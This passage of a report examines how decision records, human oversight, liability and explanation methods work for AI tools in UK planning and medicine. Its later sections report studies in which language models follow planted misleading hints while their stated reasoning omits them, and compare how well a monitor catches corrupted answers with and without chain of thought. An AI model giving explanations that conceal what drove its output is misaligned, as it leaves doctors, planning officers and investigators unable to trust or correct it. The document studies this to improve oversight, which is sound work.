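PlanAssist, which the government called Augmented Planning Decisions during its first trials, does more of the officer's work. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) says it gathers the site information on one screen and assesses whether the proposal complies with policy, giving exact citations for the officer to check. It also identifies the main objections and drafts the officer's report, including the reasons and any conditions. It records its work at each step, creating what Larter and Thacker call "a robust audit trail for every decision".

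Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, reports that PlanAssist reads drawings and photographs as well as text. Its record should therefore include what it took from each image. If the tool mistakes a high-level bathroom window for a bedroom window, a link to the drawing won't reveal the error unless the record also states how the tool read the window.

Official descriptions differ on how much judgement the tool exercises. Dezeen reports that the government's contract notice listed "evaluating planning balance" and "decision reasoning" among the tasks to automate, but MHCLG says the tool leaves these to the officer. An image in GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form with a green stamp that reads "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review."

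Good records could help settle this. If the council kept both the first draft and the final report for a few hundred applications, anyone could count how often officers changed the balance or the recommendation. A low count would give the council a reason to look more closely, but it would not prove that officers had stopped thinking, since the drafts might be good.

MHCLG also expected the prototype to change significantly during testing. A record from June may describe a tool that no longer existed by November, so the version number is especially important in a trial.

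### What the two records could show at an appeal

| Question | Xylo Core | PlanAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Which drawings and policies did the tool use? | The log links each suggestion to its sources | The officer can open each step and see the information behind it |
| Did the tool favour refusal? | It makes no recommendation, though its choice of policies could still influence the report | The record could answer this if it keeps the original recommendation |
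| What did the officer change? | The log covers what the tool supplied and what the officer kept | Public descriptions promise a record of the tool's steps but do not mention one of the officer's edits |
| Did the tool miss a relevant policy? | Only a comparison with the full set of policies would reveal this | The same |
| Why did the officer refuse? | The log can show only the reasons the officer wrote or accepted | The same |
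| Is the extension acceptable? | The log cannot settle this | The record cannot settle this |

An inspector is mainly concerned with the last question and will answer it from the drawings, the policies and the site. The records can still narrow the dispute. If a council refused the extension because of the side window, either record should show that the objection came from drawing A. The council could then withdraw that point before the appeal, leaving the inspector to consider the wall.

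Only PlanAssist could give the homeowner a different kind of argument, if it recommended approval and the officer refused. The homeowner would want the inspector to know this, but it is weak evidence that the extension is acceptable, because the officer may have seen the site from the neighbour's kitchen, which the software cannot do. The disagreement does give the council a good reason to explain its decision carefully. Officers could also become reluctant to overrule a recommendation that an applicant might later quote against them.

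### Running the decision again

An investigator can check a sepsis model's record by putting the stored measurements back into the stored model. If the model is an ordinary sum or a fixed neural network, it should return the same score. A language model may produce a different result from the same input, because it gives each possible next piece of text a probability and the software usually chooses among them partly at random. Even with a 99.9% chance of making the same choice at every step, it would reproduce a draft of 500 pieces exactly only about 61% of the time (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

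Developers can make the software always choose the most probable next piece of text, but this doesn't always remove the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which may change with the number of requests a server is handling. If two pieces are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the result can change which one the software chooses, and the rest of the text then builds on that choice.

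The council should therefore store the original output and never rely on recreating it. Rerunning the tool is still useful for measuring how stable its advice is. If 100 runs on the same application produce 55 recommendations to refuse and 45 to approve, the original recommendation was close to random, even if the draft was worded confidently.

Companies also retire the models they host. A council that uses GPT-5 through OpenAI's servers cannot keep a copy for a court case two years later. It can ask for notice in the contract and, before the model is retired, run a fixed set of past applications through it and keep the results. These would help an investigator judge whether the model tended to make a certain kind of mistake. Hospitals and councils that can afford to run their own servers could instead use a model they can download and keep, provided it is good enough for the work.

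### Private data and missing copies

A detailed record of a sepsis alert contains a patient's health data and the names of staff. Planning files contain home addresses and letters from neighbours, who sometimes mention their own illnesses. A leak can do more harm when records contain more detail. To reduce this risk, hospitals and councils can store a link to the blood result or letter instead of another copy, but this works only if the original system keeps old versions. They can also limit who may open the records and delete them once the time for complaints and legal claims has passed.

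Removing personal details before the software runs also protects privacy, but it can remove facts relevant to the decision. Leeds and its supplier plan to let Xylo Core summarise public comments after masking details of people's health, religion and politics. Suppose a neighbour writes that illness keeps her in bed in the room a proposed extension would darken. The summary might mention the loss of light but not why it would affect her so badly. The council needs to keep the original letter with the record, and the officer needs to read it.

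Xylo Core's arrangements with the model companies forbid them to keep any data they receive. This is good for residents, but it means nobody can recover a lost log from OpenAI or Google. The council decides how long to keep the data in Xylo Core, but the supplier runs the system, and some of its developers have access for maintenance. Leeds began with a three-month pilot and planned to buy the product only if the pilot succeeded. A council running such a pilot should make sure it can export the log in a usable format, because a neighbour may question a house extension long after the pilot ends. The supplier's access also gives the council good reason to keep its own copy of the log's hash codes.

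Logs record what staff do as well as what the software does. A manager could use them to rank nurses by how quickly they respond to alerts, and nurses who expect this may override an alert by clicking whichever reason closes it fastest. The hospital would then learn very little from its overrides. Nurses should give more honest reasons if the hospital agrees in advance to use the records to investigate harm and improve the tool, and not for routine performance reviews.

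### What happened and why

Neither planning log shows why the model wrote what it did, and PlanAssist's written reasoning may not be what produced its recommendation. An investigator can get better evidence by changing one stored input and running the tool again. With the sepsis model, this works like the counterfactuals described earlier, and one run is enough to show that the 03:30 alert depended on the lactate result. With a language model, the investigator would have to compare many runs with the neighbour's letter to many without it. If the tool recommended refusal in 80 of 100 runs with the letter and 30 of 100 without it, the letter clearly made a difference. This takes time and requires the original version of the tool, so it is practical for a serious complaint but not for every decision.

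The officer's thinking is just as hard to recover. The log proves only that an officer accepted a paragraph, so Leeds City Council overstates its value in describing it as "proving the human analysis step". An officer who studied the drawings for twenty minutes would leave the same entry as one who clicked without reading. Timing each click wouldn't help much, because an officer with a draft open for twenty minutes may have been on the phone. A specific reason in the officer's own words is better evidence, especially if it mentions something the software had no information about, such as how the wall would look from the neighbour's kitchen.

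## The view that a named professional must decide and answer

According to the fifth view, a named professional should make each important decision and answer for it afterwards, even if the software is usually right, because people can question a professional about the decision. If a planning officer writes that a wall would dominate the neighbour's kitchen window, the applicant can ask how the officer knows, and a manager can ask whether anyone stood in the kitchen. A log would contain only the written sentence, not the answers to these questions.

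The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue for this view in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes the commentary. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. But a diagnosis doesn't settle what to do next. Many patients differ from the people in the trials behind the guidelines, because they have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals.

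Suppose an 84-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat, and the guidelines recommend a blood thinner to prevent a stroke. She lives alone, has fallen three times this year and fears a serious bleed more than a stroke. Her doctor might reasonably agree not to prescribe the drug. Parsons and Rodman think departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, but that "someone must answer for that deviation". If the woman has a stroke, her family can ask the doctor what the two of them discussed.

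Parsons and Rodman say that the clinician must still reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out, and that a signature alone is not enough. Doctors who expect to answer for a result, or to see the patient again, weigh the options differently from a system "with nothing to lose". A regulator also can't punish a model the way it can punish a doctor, by taking away a licence.

The argument about stakes is weaker than the argument about individual circumstances. Fear of a lawsuit can lead a doctor to order a scan that does the patient no good. The company behind a model can also owe damages or lose its permission to operate. But a company can't easily supply someone who knew the patient and can explain why this treatment seemed right for her.

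Professional bodies have taken similar positions. According to its own announcement, the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, adopted policies in June 2026 that treat AI as an aid and not an autonomous decision-maker. In guidance summarised in epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the American College of Physicians tells doctors to use AI output only as an input to their judgement.

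The UK government likewise says that the planning officer remains the decision-maker when using PlanAssist. An officer has less personally at stake than a doctor, because a homeowner who goes to court challenges the council rather than the officer. But the officer can visit the site, hear from neighbours and explain a refusal. In straightforward cases, where councillors no longer decide, the officer may also be the only person who compares the draft with the actual street.

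### What each form of oversight needs

A professional can approve every output before it takes effect, check a sample, step in when an alarm sounds, or review a decision afterwards.

| Form | Information | Time | Authority | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output | The evidence behind the output, and relevant facts the software lacked | Enough for every case, including the hard ones | To reject or rewrite the output without a penalty | Doing the task without the software |
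| Review of a sample | The full record of each case, and how staff chose the sample | Soon enough to correct mistakes | To correct the decisions and suspend the system | Judging single cases and spotting patterns across them |
| Intervention on alarm | What set off the alarm, and the history of the case | Immediately, at any hour the system runs | To stop or change the action | Taking over a difficult case partway through |
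| Review after the fact | The decision record, and what happened next | Days or weeks | To reopen the decision and require changes | Investigating both the software and the professional's work |

Approval of each output offers the most control, but it is also the form of oversight that most easily becomes a formality. For example, if a doctor has two hours to approve 120 repeat prescriptions, and a proper check of the dose, the patient's other medicines and the latest test results takes three minutes, the doctor can check only 40. The doctor must approve the other 80 more or less unread, and the records will still show 120 approvals. Even reviewers with enough time may accept wrong advice.

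Named professionals also need to keep the skill that the software replaces. A planning officer who has only edited the software's drafts may struggle to notice what they leave out. Guidance from the American College of Physicians treats this loss of skill as an ethical risk for which physicians are responsible. That is a heavy responsibility for individuals, because the hospital usually decides how many cases they handle and whether they get any practice without the tool.

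Reviewing a sample takes less time than reviewing every case and can show how often a system goes wrong, but it doesn't protect the people whose cases aren't sampled. It can also miss rare, serious errors. If 6 of 3,000 automated prescriptions are dangerous, a random 10% sample has about a 53% chance of containing none of them (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53).

Alarms direct attention to the cases that seem to need it, but the software may classify a dangerous case as routine and raise no alarm. Reviewers therefore need to check some of the cases that raised none. Later review can catch what the alarms missed, but by then a patient may have taken the wrong drug for months, or approved building work may have blocked the light to a neighbour's kitchen.

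### When AI acts first

Requiring a professional's approval helps patients only if the professional improves the decision. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describes an August essay in *JAMA* which suggests that, in parts of medicine, AI alone may soon do better than doctors who use AI. According to Advisory Board (2026), the essay predicts that doctors will add errors by wrongly overruling the software. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in about 16% of 302. The study measured diagnosis, where Parsons and Rodman already accept that AI can do better, and it provides much less evidence about whether the 84-year-old should take a blood thinner.

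Repeat prescriptions are a more promising case for automation because a doctor has already chosen the treatment. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the country's first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The company Doctronic runs the software, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients must already be stable on their treatment and the trial excludes new diagnoses and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. Doctronic argues that people who can't get a renewal in time may miss doses of blood pressure medicine and risk a stroke.

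Under the plan for the 12-month trial, as described by the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, licensed professionals review every decision afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors will later check a random 10%, but in its account the first phase covers the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, so physicians would approve far more renewals in advance. Throughout the trial, pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

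Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report on how many renewals patients requested, how many the system accepted or denied, and what the supervising physician decided. After about three months, the state had received two reports that substantially complied with the contract, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

In May, while the trial was still in its first phase, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, as TechTarget reports, passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. For every 100 requests, the AI therefore recommended six or seven renewals that the physician did not endorse. Before the trial, Doctronic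 had said that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time.

A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was dangerous, since a doctor may just want a recent blood pressure reading first. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. But if doctors kept disagreeing at this rate, they would object to about 90 of every 1,000 recommended renewals, and a 10% sample would include about nine of them. The results come from a system in which a doctor checked every renewal, so they can't show how safe it would be without that check.

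It is also unclear who would answer for a harmful renewal. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says the courts have not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that such programmes can grow quickly, and Utah has already approved another company.

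Some doctors want to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026), which cites Doctronic, calls for model legislation against it. The AMA's October framework for AI agents is less absolute. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports that the framework would give AI more authority as the evidence for it grows, which is roughly what Utah is trying to do with its phases.

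For a patient whose blood pressure has been steady for two years, a doctor's approval may add little. A named physician could instead answer for the programme, including which drugs it covers, when it must call a doctor and when it should stop. But deciding that nothing has changed is itself a clinical judgement. A patient who has started to feel dizzy may not connect it with the tablets, and a doctor who knows the patient might ask about such symptoms.

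### Blame without control

A professional can answer for a decision only if they had a fair chance to get it right. In the earlier sepsis record, the software treated a pending lactate result as normal, and a doctor who saw only the low score had no reason to question it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA worries about similar cases, in which an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the doctor can't verify the inputs. Software may also misjudge a case's urgency before any doctor sees it.

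Naming the doctor as the decision-maker can reassure patients that a person is in charge, but it can also protect the supplier from liability. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The supplier of a planning tool could make the same argument if the tool omitted a conservation area and the planning officer had no sign that anything was missing.

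If only the doctors answer for the harm, the supplier also has less reason to fix the software. The supplier can correct the lactate setting once for every hospital that uses it, while doctors would have to catch the error in each patient.

### Dividing the responsibility

The AMA's framework on clinical AI liability gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) dates the framework to the last Thursday of October. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA does not think physicians should have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when so much of its development and use is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets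 vendors' indemnification clauses. Such clauses can make a customer cover the vendor's losses when someone sues.

Under an older AMA principle quoted by Nashville Medical News, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent the harm. The principle might apply to the two running examples as follows.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
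| Software treated a pending blood test as normal | The supplier, and the hospital if it knew about the setting |
| The alert threshold was too high for the ward's patients | The hospital |
| A nurse read a correct alert and dismissed it | The nurse, or the hospital if staff had too many alerts to check |
| A planning draft relied on an old drawing | The council and supplier if their systems did not share updates, and the officer if the new drawing was easy to find |
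| An officer accepted a misquoted policy with the original one click away | The officer, and the supplier for the misquotation |

Most cases involve more than one party. Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says that courts around the country increasingly hold the companies that build and deploy AI responsible for what it does. Hilbert also says that fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model, which is another reason to keep decision records.

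In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and others that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

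The AMA represents the doctors its proposal would protect, and the proposal could go too far. Much depends on what "as intended" means. If it includes checking the evidence on the screen, a doctor who ignored an obvious error would still be liable. If it only means using the tool for the right kind of patient, doctors could lose the stake in the outcome that Parsons and Rodman consider essential. A narrower rule would keep doctors responsible for errors they had the information and time to catch.

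Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally favour making developers and vendors monitor their AI systems, while the device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, opposes monitoring duties that take no account of a product's actual risk. A resolution before the Kentucky Medical Association (2026) proposed that insurers and their software vendors share malpractice liability equally if AI dictates whether treatment is medically necessary and a patient is harmed. An equal split is simple, but an insurer that ignored its vendor's warning would owe the same as the vendor.

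Sharing responsibility can leave an injured patient facing a doctor, a hospital and a supplier who all blame one another. To avoid this, the hospital could compensate the patient first and then recover the supplier's share. Compulsory insurance would make this more realistic when the supplier is a small company. Similarly, a council could correct a faulty planning assessment before settling the matter with its supplier.

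Institutions also need someone to answer for decisions made before a patient or planning application arrives. Margaret Lozovatsky, a senior medical informatics officer at the AMA, says that clinicians must still make clinical decisions, and the association lists executive accountability among the foundations of responsible AI adoption. A doctor could answer for the choice of treatment, and an executive for buying the software, setting its alert threshold and allowing only one minute for a check that takes three.

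## Whether explanations describe what the model did

Professionals accountable for a decision may rely on the software's explanation when choosing whether to follow its advice. If the explanation doesn't reflect what the model did, a doctor may accept a bad recommendation because the stated reasons looked sound, or recheck a blood result that had no effect on the score. Researchers can test for this without understanding everything inside the model. They can scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes, delete the inputs the explanation names and see whether the output changes, compare the explanation with a known cause, or plant a hint that influences the output and see whether the explanation mentions it.

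### Scrambling the model

An explanation should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced an image network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

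Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which are crisp and detailed, stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network. The signs, which show whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, were now unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer could easily miss this.

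Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model, and failing it may also prove less than it seems to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on images designed so that only one of several objects determines the label.

### Deleting what the explanation names

In a deletion test, researchers remove parts of an image a few at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. The score is the model's average confidence over the whole process, which should be low if the explanation is faithful. For comparison, researchers also remove parts in a random order.

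In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches of the scans in several ways, including painting them black and excluding them from the network's calculations.

| Order of removal | Score with patches painted black | Score with patches hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
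| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

None of these explanations did noticeably better than a random order with black patches, but all three clearly beat it with hidden patches. The black was darker than anything in the scans, so it probably disrupted the network's output wherever it appeared. A supplier could therefore make the same method look worthless or useful by choosing how to delete parts of the input. Tests on a sepsis score have a similar problem, because the software has to put something in place of a deleted lactate result.

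### Comparing the map with the disease

Researchers can compare a heat map with radiologists' markings of where a disease appears on a scan. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods this way on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the point that best represented it. Grad-CAM, which generally did best of the seven, put its brightest point inside the outline 29.4% less often than the second group did. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9%.

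A network can recognise something very well even when its map fails to locate it. The network that Saporta and colleagues studied detected support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of its map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have misrepresented the network, or it may have correctly shown that the network was using something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that location alone can't show which is true.

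Testing a saliency map by deletion as well as location helps show whether it reflects what the model used. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, studied 1,345 mammogram views that contained a cancer. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers because it looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of less dense breasts, but in only 44% of views of dense ones. In at least 94% of views, removing the most highlighted areas lowered the network's score more than removing the least highlighted ones. Many maps that missed the cancer therefore seem to have marked something the network used.

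The networks also relied less on the cancer itself in dense breasts. Part of the difference arose because dense breasts more often contained calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks that the maps located poorly. After Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences between the cases, the gap shrank from 14 missed cancers per 100 to about 8 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

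### How heat maps exposed a shortcut

Heat maps have nevertheless helped researchers find serious faults. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. As in several published systems, the images with and without COVID-19 came from different collections. In one dataset, 112,120 X-rays without the disease came from a single American hospital, and 408 X-rays with it came from scientific papers and websites. A network could score well by recognising which collection an image belonged to, which researchers call *shortcut learning*.

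The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Their heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted arrows, image edges, or the markers that show the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues treated these maps as clues and tested one clue by swapping the side markers between images with and without COVID-19. Markers typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the other markers lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This experiment is far stronger evidence than the maps are that the markers influenced the networks, but the researchers might not have thought to try it without the maps.

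Other networks had the same problem. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heat maps highlighted relevant areas of the lower lungs, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations.

These findings suggest that explanations are needed even when a model tests well. Testing at new hospitals exposed part of the problem, but some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, in both sets of images. If more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a network that partly relied on sex would also do well at new hospitals. To find a shortcut like this, someone has to examine which features the network uses.

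### Many images and one patient

A method can be good enough for an audit and still be unreliable for a single patient. In a hypothetical example, a heat map highlights the side marker in 60% of images where the network relied on it and in 5% of images where it did not. An auditor who looked at 100 images would see about 60 highlighted markers if the network relied on them and about 5 if it didn't, and could then swap the markers to confirm the result. A doctor sees one map and can't run that experiment. If the marker isn't highlighted, the network may still have relied on it, because the map fails to highlight the marker in 40% of the cases where it was used.

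In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heat maps can show when an individual prediction is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions by each network at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

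The Grad-CAM maps passed the scrambling test. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, since a map that strays outside it might indicate an error. For one of the networks, they compared how well this measure and the network's own confidence distinguished correct findings from wrong ones. At the training hospital, the map measure had an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing, while confidence had 0.646. In Hanoi, the map measure improved to 0.618 but was still worse than confidence, at 0.685.

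Combining the network's confidence with the placement of its maps hardly helped. At the training hospital, among findings given the same confidence, those with well-placed maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. A combined warning score tuned on those cases therefore treated a well-placed map as a sign of error, and it did worse in Hanoi than confidence alone. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi findings cut the share of wrong ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the best-placed maps cut it only to 50.3%.

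A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks sensible too. The mathematics of this network also limits what a map can add. If M(u, v) is the evidence for a finding at each point of the network's final layer, which has H rows and W columns, then

Σ M(u, v) = HW × (z − b)

where z is the network's score for the finding and b is a constant. Grad-CAM displays the positive part of M. It shows where the evidence behind the score lies, but it is not a second opinion on whether that evidence means disease.

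Chapagai and colleagues did not ask radiologists to read the maps. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong lung, which a measure of how much the map concentrates on the chest would miss. But rejecting every finding with a misplaced map would discard many correct ones. At Stanford, when this network correctly reported a finding, the brightest point of the map still missed the disease about 31% of the time.

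### Planting a hint in a medical question

Language models can describe their reasoning in words, so researchers can test their explanations in a different way. They ask a question, then ask it again with a misleading hint. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, they know the hint caused the change and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added a hint that named a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never mentioned it.

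The researchers also tried a deletion test. They had each model quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hint test, because a model could have used the deleted words and still reach the same answer from those that remain, for example when a patient has five signs of an illness and only one is removed.

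Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) studied a newer model on a larger scale in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They used 8,627 questions and two kinds of planted sentence. One gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other just asserted that the wrong answer was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's visible answer mentioned the planted sentence.

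| Model | Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Mentioned the evidence | Mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed, March 2026) | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often, and they mentioned it less. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer in 61% of the cases where it did not mention the assertion. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's use of the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for attributing it to the patient. In a hospital, a senior doctor's mistaken diagnosis might therefore be especially hard to correct once staff have copied it from one note to the next.

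Reasoning models also write a longer chain of thought before the visible answer. In the two open models, this text mentioned the planted sentence 81% to 98% of the time. To test whether the sentence still influenced the few chains that didn't mention it, the researchers took 40 of these from the smallest model, cut each at various points, and pasted the first part after the same question without the planted sentence. The model often still gave the wrong answer, so the earlier text must have led it there despite never mentioning the planted sentence. The wrong answer typically became at least as likely as not about a third of the way through the chain when the planted sentence gave false evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

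Researchers disagree about whether a model's reasoning is unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) by arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider a rash it had passed over. The model could then accurately explain how the rash led to its new diagnosis without mentioning the hint.

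This is a fair objection to calling an explanation false whenever it leaves something out. But if a patient's treatment went wrong because of a mistaken note, an explanation that omits the note hides the error that someone needs to correct, even if every step in it is true.

### Whether the cited sources support the text

A reader can open a cited source to see whether it exists and supports the sentence, though not whether the model used it.

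SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests for the second problem. It splits a medical answer into separate statements and uses a language model to check each one against the cited pages. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models.

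Alu and Oluwadare describe an evaluation in which physicians rated answers from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, as well supported by their sources. But an answer can get a good overall rating even if one sentence, such as the one giving the dose, is unsupported.

The public accounts of Xylo Core and PlanAssist include no figure for how often a cited planning policy supports the sentence that cites it. The accuracy that Leeds reported covers only whether the tool suggests the right policies. A draft could cite the correct policy on rear extensions and still misstate it by changing "should normally" to "must". Even a low error rate would matter in a long report. If each statement had an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, only about 13% of drafts with 40 statements would have no unsupported statements (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13).

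Officers could check every statement in a sample of drafts against the policies. To find out whether the model uses its sources, the supplier could change a policy in a test copy of the index, for example by raising a depth limit from 3 metres to 4. If a new draft cites the altered policy but still applies the 3-metre limit, the model probably relied on what it learned in training.

### What a log of reasoning can prove

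A log of a model's reasoning shows what the model wrote, which may differ from what caused its output. Alu and Oluwadare propose a log that would record "inference steps", and Gigiu suggests using summaries of a language model's reasoning as evidence in NHS safety documents. Both the log and the safety documents should label this material as the model's own account. Otherwise an investigator may treat it as a factual record of causes, like the recorded time of a blood test.

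The model's stated reasoning can still help people find errors. If PlanAssist's reasoning refers to a bedroom window where the drawing shows a bathroom, the officer can correct the mistake, whether or not it changed the recommendation. If the reasoning mentions a questionable claim from the applicant, an investigator can start by checking whether that claim affected the recommendation. A claim may also have had an effect without being mentioned, so the log needs to keep everything the model received.

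The companies that make the most capable models usually withhold the full chain of thought. This limits what Leeds can log, because Xylo Core relies on these companies' models. The reasons stored beside each suggestion are part of the visible answer, where models most often failed to mention planted hints.

Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how much harder it is to detect corrupted answers without the chain of thought. They used a second model to look for answers that a planted sentence had corrupted, set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers. It caught 78% of the corrupted answers when it could read the large open model's chain of thought, but at most 32% for any model when it could read only the visible answer. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data. Without those instructions, it caught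 46% with the chain of thought and at most 18% with only the visible answer. A hospital choosing between two otherwise similar models would have good reason to prefer the one whose full reasoning it can store.

### Testing a particular tool

The most direct test is to plant known causes in realistic cases and run them through the tool in the form that staff use. Applicants for planning permission write their own supporting statements, so a council could test PlanAssist like this:

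1. Run 300 past applications several times each, to see how much the recommendation varies by itself.
2. Add a sentence to each applicant's statement claiming that a senior officer has already found the design acceptable, and run them again.
3. Count the applications where the sentence clearly changed the recommendation, and check how often the written reasons mention it.
4. Repeat this with a sentence that makes no difference to the recommendation, and count how often the reasons cite it anyway.

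If the sentence about the senior officer changed 80 recommendations and the reasons mentioned it in 20 of those cases, the explanations would have disclosed this influence only 25% of the time. Even if the reasons mentioned it in all 80 cases, the true rate of omission could still be almost 4%. The council would also have to plant other influences, such as an outdated drawing or the applicant's name, because the tool's explanations may include some influences but omit others. It would need to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

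For an X-ray tool, the hospital could swap side markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, or cover a medical device, and check whether the maps highlight the changes that move the score most. It should also repeat the comparison by Chapagai and colleagues on its own scans. If the maps add nothing beyond the model's confidence score, the hospital has little reason to show them beside each patient's X-ray, although its safety team may still want them for audits.

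## Whether clinicians and planning officers catch wrong advice

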